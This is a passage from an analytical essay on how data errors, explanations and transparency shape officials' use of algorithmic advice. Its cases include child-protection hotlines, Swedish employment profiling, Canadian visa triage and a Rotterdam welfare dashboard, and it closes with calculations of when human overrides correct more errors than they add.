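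The errors she misses may also be the more common kind. The 97% in the police example holds only if the officer and the system make mistakes independently. But officers supply much of the data that police systems learn from. If patrols usually wait by the highway, most recorded arrests will be there, even if half the robbers escape through side streets. The system will then recommend the highway because officers have usually gone there, and the officer will take this as confirmation. Their agreement is much weaker evidence than the 97% suggests, because both have learned from the same patrols.

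Correcting the data can then make officials less likely to follow the advice. If the police added reliable reports from the side streets, the system would start recommending those streets, which would surprise officers. Selten and colleagues similarly argue that when developers remove bias from a system, its advice will tend to contradict people who share that bias. An agency that saw more overrides after correcting its data might wrongly conclude that the correction had failed.

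Experience of wrong advice may lead judges to reject good advice too. In their "low trust" model, Raji and Liu assume that a judge follows advice less as the share of past advice that proved wrong rises, so each mistake she learns of reduces her reliance on later advice, even advice based on perfect data. In another model, she has limited capacity to act on "high risk" predictions and follows them less as they become more frequent. A fault that produced many false alarms could therefore lead her to disregard correct warnings. Raji and Liu explored these assumptions in simulations based on the Dane County data, but they have not shown that judges behave this way.

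The low trust model also assumes that the judge learns the true outcome. A hotline worker often doesn't, and may count a score as a mistake whenever it differs from her own judgment. She would then lose trust in a system that correctly scored families she had misjudged, and keep trusting one that made the same errors she did. To find these shared errors, her agency would have to check the files behind some of the scores that staff accepted without question, as well as those behind the scores they complained about.

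## Explaining a decision when the data behind it are doubtful

Officials usually have to give reasons for their decisions, often by law. Suppose a hotline worker closes a call partly because the family's score is low, and a teacher later asks her why. She may have to say why the model gave that score, whether the facts fed into it are true, and why closing the call was right. Most explanation tools deal only with the score, which depends on the model's weights and inputs. They don't check the facts against what happened in the family, or justify the decision, which also depends on the agency's rules, the caller's account and what the worker thought mattered most.

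### What an explanation of a score contains

A common method divides the score among the inputs. In a logistic regression, the contribution of an input x with weight b is

contribution = b × (x − average value of x)

This is how far the input moves the log-odds from where they would be for a child with average values. The invented model used earlier to trace faulty records started at −2.0, added 0.4 for each earlier report and added 1.5 for an earlier foster care placement. Suppose children in the county average 1 report and 0.2 placements, meaning that one in five has lived in foster care. A child with average values then has log-odds of −2.0 + 0.4 + 0.3 = −1.3. The table explains the score of the child with three reports and one placement, first with the true record and then with the zeros that the database wrongly returned:

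| | True record | False zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds with average values | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| Earlier reports | 0.4 × (3 − 1) = +0.8 | 0.4 × (0 − 1) = −0.4 |
| Earlier placement | 1.5 × (1 − 0.2) = +1.2 | 1.5 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.3 |
| Total log-odds | 0.7 | −2.0 |
| Probability of harm | 67% | 12% |

The explanation based on false zeros shows exactly how the model arrived at 12%, but it is wrong about the child. Put into words, the explanation is that the risk is below average because nobody has reported this child before and the child has never lived in foster care. A worker who repeated this to the teacher would be wrong on both points and would probably not notice unless she already knew the family.

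The false zeros also look unimportant because they contribute only −0.4 and −0.3, compared with +0.8 and +1.2 for the true values. Most children have never lived in foster care, so a zero is close to the average and hardly moves the score. If a model had a hundred inputs and the screen listed only the largest contributions, it would probably leave out the entries the worker most needed to check. A more useful screen would show how much the score would change if an entry were wrong. For the placement, that change is 1.5, whether the database returns a 0 or a 1.

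### An experiment with visa and asylum cases

In the Dutch police experiment, explanations had no significant effect on officers' trust, but the scenarios had no correct answers. *Will Algorithms Blind People?* (Janssen, Hartog and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people make better decisions when they can see how a system reached its advice. Participants granted or refused 30 applications for asylum or a residence permit under the rules of the Dutch immigration service, and every case had an undisputed right answer.

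Participants worked without advice, with advice from business rules, or with advice from a machine-learning model. Business rules are if-then rules that people write to reflect the law. Participants could look up the rules and the input data behind each of their recommendations. The machine-learning model gave a recommendation and a level of certainty, but no reasons. Half of the recommendations from each system were wrong, some because the researchers had entered false input data, and others because a rule did not suit the case or the model had learned from faulty examples.

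The table shows the average number of correct decisions out of 30:

| | No advice | Machine learning | Business rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants without experience | 21.20 | 23.13 | 24.33 |
| Participants with experience | 25.20 | 26.17 | 27.27 |
| All participants | 23.20 | 24.65 | 25.80 |

Participants did best with the system whose reasoning they could see, but only by 1.15 cases over machine learning. The paper does not make clear whether the same people worked under all three conditions. If they were different people, the margin of error is about one case either way. Experience made a bigger difference, about 3.3 cases. But almost all the participants were master's students, and "experienced" meant that they had applied for a visa themselves, not that they had worked as officials deciding cases.

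It is odd that the advice helped, because yes-or-no advice that is wrong half the time is no better than tossing a coin. Anyone who always followed it would have got 15 cases right. Participants clearly did not always follow it, so the improvement probably came from something else on the screen. For example, the rules may have reminded them what to check, and they may have used the model's certainty to judge which advice to doubt.

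Seeing the input data may have mattered as much as seeing the rules. If the case description gave an applicant's income as €1,500 a month and the system had used €2,500, a careful participant could compare the two and spot the mistake. Janssen and colleagues report only total scores, so we don't know how many false inputs people caught this way. The method also needs a correct second source. Participants had the case description, but a hotline worker often has only the database. Even the most successful group, experienced people with business rules, got almost three cases in 30 wrong.

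### The Swedish employment service

Sweden's public employment service has used explanations in real decisions. Its system helps to decide who can join Prepare and Match, a programme launched in 2020 that offers jobseekers training or guidance from a provider they choose. Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson (2024) studied the system in *Trustworthy AI in the public sector*, using documents and 15 interviews with managers, strategists and caseworkers. The agency refused them access to the model.

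A neural network first estimates a person's chance of finding a job within six months. The agency trained it on 1.1 million profiles collected over ten years. Its inputs include age, gender, education, earlier unemployment, and the levels of income and unemployment in the person's postal area. The system then compares this chance and the person's current days of unemployment with thresholds that the agency adjusts to suit its budget and targets. It classifies the person as too close to the job market to need the programme, suitable for it, or too far from the job market. Under the thresholds of December 2021, someone with a 50% chance after 500 days of unemployment was classified as suitable. Close to a threshold, the system sometimes reverses the result at random so that the agency can study the programme's effects.

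Caseworkers saw the recommendation and a ranked list of the ten most important factors, while jobseekers got a computer-generated text that listed four. In one example, these four were the person's unemployment duration, unemployment history, city of residence and working time. The agency told caseworkers not to change the text and to follow the recommendation in most cases. They had to contact a special working group to override a negative recommendation.

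A neural network combines its inputs in too many ways for anyone to see what each one contributed, as the table above allows. The agency therefore used a method called LIME, which makes small changes to a person's data, records how the network's estimate responds, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The explanation lists the inputs with the largest weights. Because LIME only approximates the network, it can produce different lists for the same prediction, or a list that does not match what the network did. Berman and colleagues infer these problems from known weaknesses of LIME. They had no access to the model, so they could not measure how often the problems occurred in Sweden.

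Other problems came from the agency's own choices. Its programmers made current unemployment duration appear first on every list, although the text introduced the factors with "In your case". The network does not use this duration, which matters only when the system applies the thresholds. For people who have been out of work for a long time, it probably makes less difference than their estimated chance of finding a job. And if the system had reversed a result at random, the list of factors could not have included the real reason.

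The list also left out the value of each factor and whether it counted for or against the person. A jobseeker who read "your city of residence" couldn't tell which city the agency had on file, or whether it still had the address she left two years ago.

Neither caseworkers nor jobseekers learned the jobseeker's estimated chance of finding a job, the thresholds or the system's accuracy. One caseworker said, "I absolutely think it is a black box." Suppose two people have been unemployed for a long time, one with a 5% chance of finding a job and the other with a 45% chance. Both may count as too far from the job market, but the second is close to the threshold, which would be a good argument to put to the special working group. The system gave correct recommendations for 68% of past cases overall and 56% of those involving young people. Knowing this would have given a caseworker more reason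 to question a recommendation about a 20-year-old.

Berman and colleagues compare these explanations with a sample letter from Sweden's social insurance agency. The letter tells a person that her sickness benefit will fall from half to a quarter because she has worked 24 hours a week, which is more than half time. Because the letter states the deciding fact and the limit it exceeded, she knows what to dispute and what evidence to send if she actually worked 18 hours.

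A simple enough model can support a letter like this. In an example by Berman and colleagues, a jobseeker's need for support is 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the programme is open to people who score between 3 and 7. Good job prospects where she lives subtract 3 points, a long history of unemployment adds 5, and looking for part-time work adds 2. The agency had tested two simpler models, which were 66% and 74% accurate. They predicted how long people would be unemployed, so the comparison with 68% is rough. Denmark's employment service used a decision tree with only five variables, small enough for a caseworker to show to a jobseeker. One variable was the jobseeker's own confidence about finding work, which she can confirm or correct immediately.

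Berman and colleagues also suggest letting people change an input and see how the result changes. They mean this for questions such as whether moving to Stockholm would help, but the same method would show how much the result depends on a doubtful entry. In the invented child-protection model, a worker who suspected a missing foster care record could change the placement from 0 to 1 and see the probability rise from 12% to 38%. She still wouldn't know whether the record was missing, but she would know that it mattered enough to call and check.

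The study covers the first version of the programme, which the agency, Arbetsförmedlingen, replaced in April 2023. The agency has since revised the tool, and its description of provider ratings indicates that the tool was still in use around early 2025. Sweden's parliamentary ombudsman, JO, has dealt with a more basic obstacle to explaining decisions at the agency. The agency's computer system had a character limit, so staff sent the reasons in a separate document, which could be mistaken for another decision. The agency told the ombudsman that this limit was unacceptable.

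### Data provenance

Data provenance is the record of where each value came from and how people or software changed it on the way. Kalo, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance*, contrast explanations based on a model's inputs with "trace-based" ones, which cover everything that led to a result, including the sources and the preparation of the data. For the hotline worker, provenance would separate entries that look identical in the model. These are invented examples:

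| Model input | Provenance | What the worker could truthfully say |
|---|---|---|
| 0 earlier reports | The search ran and found no match in records since 2010 | "This county has no report about the child since 2010." |
| 0 earlier reports | The search failed and the software entered a zero | "We don't know whether anyone has reported this child before." |
| 1 earlier placement | The software matched a foster care record by name and date of birth only | "The placement may belong to another child, so I am checking." |

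Robodebt's officials would also have benefited from a note beside each fortnight's income marking it as the yearly total divided by 26. They and the people they wrote to would then have known that nobody had recorded those earnings for that fortnight.

An entry can have a complete provenance record and still be false. If an AI-written summary confused a mother's son with her nephew, the record would lead back to the false sentence. But it would also show which tool drafted the sentence and which social worker approved it, so the hotline worker would know whom to call.

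Raw provenance is also too detailed to read during a call. Allegheny's model had more than 100 factors for each child, and each could have passed through several databases and conversions. Kalo and colleagues therefore built a prototype chatbot that answers a user's questions using the provenance record. In one test, a user asked how a computer-learned definition of "Oscar-winning actor" treated actors who had won for something other than acting, and the chatbot replied that its data did not cover this. A hotline worker would need the same kind of answer about a failed search.

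The test is only a first step. One language model played six types of user and another judged the conversations, so no officials took part. Average marks for correctness ranged from 4.2 to 5.0 out of 5, but these marks mostly measured whether the answers matched the information the chatbot had, so a chatbot could earn full marks for repeating a false record. The chatbot also can't report a failed search unless the software recorded the failure, and the software may have stored a zero instead.

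### What visa applicants can learn in Canada

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses a model that is easy to explain, but applicants see very little of the explanation. According to its *Question Period Note* (2026), IRCC introduced automated triage for online visitor visa applications from China and India in 2018 and extended it to those from all other countries in 2022. The system sorts applications and automatically approves the eligibility part of some straightforward ones. It can't refuse an application or recommend a refusal, so officers make every refusal.

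In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined the department's impact assessment and an outside technical review. The model is a decision tree, which sorts applications through a series of either-or questions. The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the tree because it was easier to explain.

IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* states that the tools use if-then rules but does not disclose the rules, to prevent fraud. According to the impact assessment, even the officers who decide on applications do not know the rules or see the system's analysis. This should stop the triage from influencing them, but it also means that they can't tell an applicant why an application was not approved automatically, or notice that a wrong entry was the reason.

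Preventing fraud is a fair reason to keep the rules secret. If applicants knew that a certain bank balance led to automatic approval, some would borrow that amount for a week. It is a weaker reason to keep applicants from seeing which facts about them the department used, since they could correct a wrong date or salary without knowing how the decision tree uses it.

Das and colleagues also analysed Reddit posts dated from June 2021 to September 2025. In one, a traveller with a four-hour stopover in Canada had been refused a transit visa because his finances were "insufficient", although he reported having C$1,500 for the stay. His friend asked, "Is this not enough?" Users answered such questions by guessing at what might help, such as proof of property or a letter from an employer. The posts are not a representative sample, and only about 5% concerned visitor visas. They are also better evidence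 about officers than about the triage system, since only officers can refuse applications.

Applicants now get more information. According to IRCC's *Explaining application refusals*, the department has included the officer's notes with most refusals of temporary applications since 29 July 2025, and of permanent applications since 26 May 2026. Most of the Reddit posts probably predate this change. The department may remove parts of the notes, but an applicant who goes to the Federal Court can have the court request the complete reasons. Two days after the policy began, The PIE News quoted a critic who called the early notes "disappointingly brief and surface-level", though two days is a short time to judge them.

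A more specific reason can help an applicant find a false fact. Powell (2026) describes Kémy Adé, a health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. In February 2026, Canada's immigration department refused her application for permanent residence because of her job duties. According to a Toronto Star report quoted in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, the refusal described her work as wiring control circuits and building robot panels. A disclaimer mentioned generative AI but stated that an officer had verified all of its output and that the AI had not made or recommended the decision.

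The disclaimer could be accurate about who decided without reassuring Adé. The department bars generative AI from supporting decisions on applications, but its briefing lists creating summaries as a use of generative AI. A false summary can lead an officer to refuse someone even if it contains no recommendation. Adé's refusal may have followed correctly from the duties described, but those duties weren't hers. She could see this at once because the department had listed them. The traveller with the stopover got only a general reason, so he couldn't tell whether the officer had misread his bank balance or thought C$1,500 was too little.

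### Whether human reasons are any better

One could object that this holds computers to a standard that people don't meet. Officials also leave things out of their reasons, and sometimes decide first and find reasons later. In Douglas County, caseworkers blamed high scores on criminal records that the model did not include. Canadian visa officers use a spreadsheet tool called Chinook that condenses applications and can generate notes for a refusal. Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration* quotes an on-screen message that asks officers to write their own note if the generated one does not reflect their reasons, but an officer with a long queue might not do so. *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that a Canadian adjudicator relied on a "phantom" citation in taking away a man's refugee status.

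An official's account of what swayed her may be less accurate than an explanation of a score, so the objection is correct on that point. The contributions in a logistic regression add up exactly to the score, but a caseworker cannot break down her own judgement that way.

But people who receive a decision usually need to know whether it is justified more than they need to know what the official was thinking. The sickness benefit letter would serve its purpose even if the official had decided before looking up the rule. If the woman proves she worked 18 hours a week, his reason fails, whatever his motives. In the refugee case, too, anyone could look up the citation, and the judge held that the error undermined the decision.

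Reasons found after a decision do more harm when they hide the influence of a doubtful score. Suppose the worker closed the call mainly because of the 12% score but wrote that the caller's account was vague. That may be true, and may even be reason enough. But if the county discovers next month that its searches were returning false zeros, nothing in her note will show that the case may need reopening. The county could store the score she saw, its inputs, and the provisional decision she made before seeing it. It could then find the closed calls with false zeros, starting with those where the score had changed her mind.

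Officials also need to be free to include what they know about the data when they explain a decision. A Swedish caseworker knew that the agency had an old address for a jobseeker but could not say so in the letter, because her instructions were not to change its wording.

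## Whether transparency gives officials more freedom to decide

A Swedish caseworker could know a relevant fact without being free to use it. A hotline worker may instead be free to depart from a score but have no idea what went into it. Showing her more of that information may make her freer, depending on what one means by freedom and who else gets to see it.

### Two accounts of autonomy

On one account, officials are autonomous when rules, superiors and software do not interfere with their decisions, however they make them. On the other, they are autonomous when they can examine the reasons for a decision and act on the ones they find good.

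An official can easily be free from interference without acting on reasons she has examined. For example, a worker in an office where nobody checks may close calls on a hunch and never ask whether her hunches are any good. A colleague whose software makes her open the family's file before closing a call faces more interference, but she is better placed to decide for good reasons.

The same disclosure can therefore increase one kind of autonomy and reduce the other. Suppose the county starts showing workers the records behind each score, and the system also logs which records they open, how long they spend on each family, and whether they follow the score. A worker who finds a false conviction in the records can reject the score because of it, but her supervisor can see that she did so and that she spent forty seconds on the previous family.

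A worker's ability to act on reasons she has examined matters more to the families than her freedom from interference, because they gain nothing if she uses that freedom carelessly. But she needs some of that freedom to act on those reasons. If the disclosure helps her find the false conviction but she still has to follow the score, she knows why her decision is wrong but can't correct it.

### A dashboard in Rotterdam

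Rotterdam's welfare department introduced a dashboard in 2021 for the work coaches who help benefit recipients find jobs. It lists a coach's clients, with details such as their age, the date of the last contact and whether a CV is missing, but it is not a risk score. *The Digital Welfare State* (Kersing, 2026) draws on 34 interviews with coaches, managers and quality officers in September and October 2021, and on seven meetings and workshops.

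Before the dashboard, managers handed out files, and one coach recalled that only managers had an overview of the caseload. With the dashboard, coaches could look up their own clients and plan their work. One said approvingly, "I don't have to ask anyone else for information." But colleagues and managers could also see the figures, including which files were incomplete, and coaches received a weekly list of missing data. One manager quoted a team as saying, "I've completely lost my sense of autonomy."

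Most of the coaches who felt more in control had volunteered to help introduce the dashboard. They already liked working with data, and some had a say in what the dashboard showed. We therefore can't tell from the interviews whether the other coaches would have felt the same with more training or more influence. Kersing also did the fieldwork during the rollout and the pandemic, when caseloads were unusually high. Still, people using the same tool in the same job reacted in opposite ways, and both reactions make sense, because the coaches had gained information about their clients and lost some privacy in their work.

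The loss of privacy also affected the data. Some coaches used the first meeting with a new client to fill in every field the dashboard required, even those they thought irrelevant to that person, partly to stay off the weekly list. Another coach admitted, "You did the registration to avoid the control." An entry made for that reason may be accurate, but the coach has little motive to make sure, and anyone who later builds a model from these files will see only that the field was filled in.

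### Four effects on a decision

Disclosure can give an official grounds for disagreeing with an algorithm's advice. It can also persuade her to accept wrong advice, overload her with information, or show her superiors when she has overridden the algorithm.

Evidence that transparency gives officials grounds to disagree with an algorithm comes mainly from interviews. Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed 13 practitioners in children's services in Britain and the United States about three tools. Nine described combining the tool's advice with their own judgement, five said they ignored it, and one would sometimes defer to it. Some belonged to more than one group. Those who combined the two could usually name many of the tool's data sources and describe its limits, while those who ignored it often could not. One of the latter refused to change a decision because she thought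 the tool used only old data, when the data were regularly updated.

This doesn't prove that understanding a tool leads people to use it well, because practitioners who find a tool useful may take more trouble to learn about it. Training did not explain the difference, since people with the same training understood the same tool very differently. Five of the 13 were not yet using the tool they discussed, so their answers were predictions about themselves.

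Two of Snow's interviewees show that knowing about faults in the data is not enough if an official has no way to do anything about them. Both used a British dashboard that flagged children at risk, and both knew that its data were often out of date. One used the flags only to decide which children to discuss first. She then gave partner organisations two weeks' notice so that they could bring current information to the meeting, and she had joined a pilot to make the data more up to date. The other had once gone to a school about a flagged child, only to learn that the child had died. She had complained repeatedly about the data but nothing had changed, and she ignored the tool.

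Advice can also give officials grounds for disagreeing with their managers. Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021), in *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, held a workshop with 35 to 40 Danish caseworkers, nine or ten of whom had worked in job centres. The caseworkers discussed a fictional client, a 40-year-old woman with arthritis and early signs of depression, and voted on what an algorithm should do:

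| Decision | Algorithm may decide | Algorithm may advise | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to request medical records | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| Whether to begin with a gentle internship | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Whether the internship is going well | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| Whether her health calls for an easier internship | 1 | 13 | 7 |

Job centres pay doctors for medical records, and managers have to approve the cost. The caseworkers thought a recommendation from an algorithm would strengthen their request for approval. They also wanted to be able to tell a client that a proposal had helped most people in the same situation. In both cases, they wanted advice to help justify their decisions rather than to help make them. A caseworker who already knows what she wants to do gains more freedom if the algorithm agrees with her, and may lose some if it doesn't.

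The votes were about imaginary tools, and even the simplest decision looked harder in the follow-up interviews. Some clients would take a request for their medical records as a sign of distrust, so a caseworker might wait to ask until she knew them better. The real tool that Danish job centres were using to predict long-term unemployment was less popular than the imaginary ones. Flügge and colleagues found that caseworkers struggled to understand its prediction, and that its value was unclear to both caseworkers and the unemployed. This tool was probably the same five-variable decision tree that looks easy to explain. If so, even a simple model can leave staff unsure what its output is for.

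Experiments give some support for the second effect, persuasion. Selten and colleagues cite one study in which explanations helped people spot an algorithm's mistakes and another in which they persuaded people to follow incorrect recommendations. The two results are compatible because an explanation based on a false zero can alert a worker who remembers the family to the error, but mislead a worker who has never heard of them.

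Extra information overloads officials mostly by taking up their time. If reading the records behind a score takes four minutes, a worker who handles 30 calls in a shift would need two hours to read them all. Even data quality tags slowed some people down in the flat-hunting experiment. Officials may also have to supply the information that the system displays. Rotterdam's coaches had about 120 clients each and thought 80 would be manageable. They estimated that dashboard-related administration took 70–80% of their time and left the rest for clients. If that is roughly right, they had less chance to learn things about a person that the dashboard has no field for.

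Exposure can stop an official from acting on a good reason even when she has found one. Suppose that either following the score or overriding it is the right choice, and that any mistake will come to light. Let q be how likely she thinks it is that the advice is wrong, C_f what it costs her personally to follow wrong advice, and C_o what it costs her to override advice that was right. If she considers only her own position, she will override when

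q × C_f > (1 − q) × C_o, which means q > C_o / (C_o + C_f)

If wrongly overriding a score is as bad for a worker as wrongly accepting one, she overrides whenever she thinks the score is more likely wrong than right. Now suppose the county sends supervisors a monthly list of overrides but no list of accepted scores, and a mistaken override becomes four times as bad for her as a mistaken acceptance. She will then override only if she is more than 80% sure the score is wrong. If she learns from the records that a score is 70% likely to be wrong, she will still follow it.

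Real officials care about more than blame, and having to explain an override might also make them think harder. None of this fieldwork measured how often officials gave up a justified override because a superior would see it. The Rotterdam interviews show that staff changed what they recorded when others could see it, so visibility would probably change some decisions too.

### What the agency discloses, and to whom

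"Transparency" covers several kinds of disclosure, and they help with different faults:

| Disclosure | What the official can learn | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The data about the case | Whether an entry is false, old or missing | She has no time to check it, or nothing to check it against |
| The model | Which entries raise or lower the score | A clear account of the arithmetic makes a false entry more convincing |
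| Error rates | How often the advice is wrong in similar cases | An overall average hides the groups for whom it does worse |
| Her own record | When she departs from the advice, and how those cases turned out | Superiors use the same figures to rank staff |

A worker who suspects that two men with the same name share a file needs to see the data. Error rates won't help her check this, but they might show that the model does badly for families who have just moved to the county, whose files can be accurate but contain little information. Publishing the model's weights would reveal neither problem.

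A hotline worker's own record could give her the feedback that hotline workers mostly lack, although the county often won't know what happened after she closed a call. It matters a great deal who else sees the figures. In Rotterdam, one coach called the comparison with colleagues "a kind of competition", and Kersing found that some coaches concentrated on clients who were likely to make progress. A county could show each worker only her own figures. That would make it harder for the county to find workers who override the score carelessly, so it might still want supervisors to read a random sample of cases, including ones where the worker accepted the score.

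### Feeling less free and less responsible

Unlike interviews, survey experiments can separate the effect of a tool from everything else that changes in an office when it arrives, because they give people similar written scenarios with and without AI. Xiao and colleagues (2026) published one such experiment, *Reduced perceived discretion, diminished felt accountability, and ineffective gender representation*, in *Government Information Quarterly*. It had 399 respondents and a two-by-two design that varied AI assistance and gender representation (broadly, whether officials share the gender of the people they serve).

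AI assistance reduced felt accountability, an official's sense of being answerable for a decision. The researchers divided this into three parts: whether officials expect to have to account for a decision, whether they accept the right of others to judge it, and whether they think those others know enough to do so. The first fell most. Reduced discretion was a key reason, which suggests that people who felt less free to choose also felt less answerable for the choice. Gender representation made the decline worse, which the researchers had not expected.

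In *How does the usage of artificial intelligence affect felt administrative accountability* (Deng and Sun, 2024), AI lowered felt accountability among 190 traffic police by changing how much discretion they felt they had.

This is fairly good evidence that AI assistance changes how officials feel about a decision, at least when they read about the decision in a survey. The role of discretion is less certain, because an experiment can control whether people have AI but not how free they then feel. Some other feature of AI, such as the impression that the agency has already approved its answer, might lower both discretion and accountability.

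Officials may not mind losing discretion. Wang, Xie and Li (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, types of decisions, and street-level bureaucrats*, found that AI lowered perceived discretion but made people more willing to carry out the decision. They may have trusted the decision more, or found it easier to carry out because they would not bear all the blame. An agency that measured only willingness would count the tool as a success either way.

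All three experiments compared having AI with not having it. None compared an opaque system with a transparent one, so they can't show whether disclosure would restore the sense of discretion or responsibility. The experiment by Selten and colleagues varied explanations, but it measured officers' trust in the advice rather than how free they felt to decide.

### Where the discretion goes

When a tool narrows the choices of frontline staff, someone else has usually made those choices in advance. Suppose a county gets 10,000 calls a year, spread evenly over scores from 1 to 20, and workers need a supervisor's approval to close any call that scores 18 or more, much as in Allegheny. The rule covers 1,500 calls. If a manager lowers the threshold to 16, it covers 2,500. Workers can then no longer close those additional 1,000 calls on their own, even though the manager has not considered any of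 the families individually.

Fest, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Data Professionals in the Police*, studied the people who make such choices in the Dutch police. They interviewed 21 data professionals, a loose term for staff who design algorithms or handle large amounts of data, and observed four of their meetings. Most of the professionals were new to the job and had no experience of street policing. Managers often could not say what they wanted from a system, so the data professionals came up with an interpretation, which the managers generally accepted.

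Their choices included which scores counted as low, medium or high risk, and when a system was good enough to try out. In most cases there was no common standard for accuracy or readiness. One interviewee described a display that had to turn green before a system could go live. When asked how the team had decided what counted as green, he said that "those are the kind of things data scientists just kinda make up".

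Choosing the data is also a form of discretion. Another interviewee discussed including signs of improving behaviour in a model. He regarded this as a way to raise the model's score, "just quality, not ethics". But an officer or judge would once have decided case by case whether to count this kind of evidence in a person's favour. On the hotline, the same choice determines whether a model includes only a mother's hospital admission or also the treatment she completed.

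The data professionals cared about fairness and privacy, but most felt the responsibility was not really theirs. About 85% pointed to the complexity of the organisation, saying that managers made some decisions and that colleagues or users would catch mistakes. Twelve of the 21 said a system was only an experiment. One said "no one gets shot because I put something at the top of a list", then conceded that the list does determine what the police pursue.

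Combined with the survey experiments, this is worrying. The data professional feels less responsible because an officer will check the advice, while the officer may feel less responsible because the advice came from a system. The evidence for these two effects comes from different people and methods, and no study has followed one system through both groups. But if both effects occur in the same system, a false record could get past two people who each expected the other to deal with it.

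Measuring user satisfaction is unlikely to reveal the problem. Of the 18 data professionals who discussed how they judged their work, 15 considered user satisfaction the most important factor. But the Dutch officers in the experiment by Selten and colleagues trusted advice more when it matched what they already thought, so a system that repeats its users' mistakes could still score well on satisfaction.

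Fest and colleagues studied one large force that builds many of its own systems and was already working on new guidelines when they published. Agencies that buy software may control even fewer of these choices.

Disclosing a threshold doesn't give the choice back to frontline staff. A hotline worker who knows that the cut-off is 18 still can't change it to 17. Rotterdam went a little further by appointing some coaches as "key-users", who collected colleagues' complaints and could ask the data team to alter the dashboard. This gave some frontline staff a real say, but the data team made only changes that suited every team. Two specialised teams, which between them worked with asylum seekers, former prisoners and people with multiple problems, could not get the changes they needed. They had thought from the start that the dashboard was a poor fit for complicated clients, and the project eventually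 dropped both teams.

Frontline staff still decide what to write down, and designers depend on those choices. Some of Rotterdam's coaches recorded as little as possible to save time for their clients. That may have helped those clients, but it left the dashboard incomplete for everyone else. Staff who lose control over the decision may use their control over the data instead.

### Whether less discretion would be fairer

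Much of this assumes that officials should have discretion, but there is a serious case against it. Selten and colleagues note that researchers have linked discretion to biased, discriminatory and even unlawful decisions, and that algorithms can make decisions more consistent. If one hotline worker investigates 30% of a certain kind of call and another investigates 60%, a family's treatment depends on who answers, and few people would defend that as respect for professional judgement.

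In one example from Snow's interviews, practitioners considered a boy whom the tool rated as low risk apart from poor school attendance. They also heard that an almost identical case had been closed the week before and that the child had turned out to be a victim of abuse. Several said they would now be more cautious about the boy. Seven of the nine practitioners who combined advice with their own judgement showed this or a similar bias. Snow acknowledges that learning from a mistake is reasonable, but one case is very weak evidence about the next, and the boy would have been treated differently if his file had arrived a week earlier.

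Vredenburgh (2023) argues in *AI and bureaucratic discretion* that AI systems often behave like indifferent bureaucrats rather than neutral instruments, and that they make an agency's moral outlook more uniform. In an ordinary office, one worker may be strict about missed appointments while another asks why the mother missed them, which is unfair to the families who get the strict worker. But if a model treats every missed appointment as neglect, no family has its reasons considered.

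Consistency is most valuable when the data are accurate and cover what matters. Robodebt was highly consistent, and it made the same mistake about everyone with uneven earnings. During the Allegheny glitch, workers' discretion protected some families from scores that were too low. Kentucky's judges, however, tended to use their discretion more harshly against Black defendants. Neither example shows whether discretion would help at another agency, because that depends on whether its staff know relevant things that its records leave out.

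An agency could test part of this by having two workers independently assess the same sample of calls, then comparing how often they disagree when the family's records are complete and when they are incomplete. Frequent disagreement over complete records would be a good reason to tighten the rules. If workers disagree mainly over incomplete records, a rule based on those records would make their decisions more consistent but not more accurate, and the county would do better to fill the gaps first.

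## What human oversight needs in order to correct errors

Human oversight means that a person can check, correct or stop a system's output. An official who is free to depart from algorithmic advice will correct some errors and add others, so oversight reduces errors only if she corrects more than she adds.

### Counting corrections and new mistakes

Suppose a system gives yes-or-no advice, such as whether to investigate a call, and every case has a right answer. Let p be the share of cases in which the advice is wrong, h the share of wrong advice that the official overrides, and f the share of right advice that she overrides. With only two options, overriding wrong advice always produces a right decision, and overriding right advice always produces a wrong one. Oversight therefore helps only if

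p × h > (1 − p) × f

The table works this out for 1,000 cases, using invented rates:

| | p | h | f | Errors in the advice | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 10% | 40% | 10% | 100 | 40 | 90 | 150 |
| Worse data | 30% | 40% | 10% | 300 | 120 | 70 | 250 |
| Ordinary data, plus access to the original records | 10% | 70% | 3% | 100 | 70 | 27 | 57 |

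With ordinary data, the official is four times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice, but her overrides still increase the number of errors by half. Right advice is nine times as common as wrong advice, so she would reduce errors only if she were more than nine times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice.

With worse data, the same official corrects more errors than she adds, but the number of people who get a wrong decision still rises from 150 to 250. This calculation assumes that she spots errors as well as before, which is doubtful if she relies on the same records as the model. If the share of the model's errors she corrects (h) fell to 20%, she would correct 60 errors and add 70.

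Access to the original records helps an official spot false entries and trust true ones. The Allegheny workers' corrections suggest that this can happen in practice, although nobody has measured h and f there.

Counting overrides would mislead an agency here. The official overrides the advice in 130 cases with ordinary data, 190 with worse data and 97 when she can see the original records, which is when she does best. The share of her overrides that are right is more useful. If it is above half, she is reducing errors. That share is 31% with ordinary data, 63% with worse data and 72% with the original records. An agency could estimate it by checking a sample of overridden cases, but to find out how many errors she misses, it would also have to check cases in which she accepted the advice.

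Some errors are also worse than others. If the advice in all 1,000 cases was to close the call, the official with ordinary data finds 40 children who need a visit and sends investigators to 90 families who don't. A county that considers missing a child more than 2.25 times as bad as making a needless visit would still want her to review the advice.

It is often unclear what makes a risk score wrong, because a sound forecast can still fail to match the outcome. Data faults are easier to deal with, because an agency can count advice as wrong if correcting the record would change it.

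### A test with used cars

In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) measured how often people override right and wrong advice from an AI model. They asked 240 people with some experience of buying or assessing used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. Each person saw 16 listings with photographs, technical details and the model's advice, which was right 75% of the time. Three car experts supplied the correct answers.

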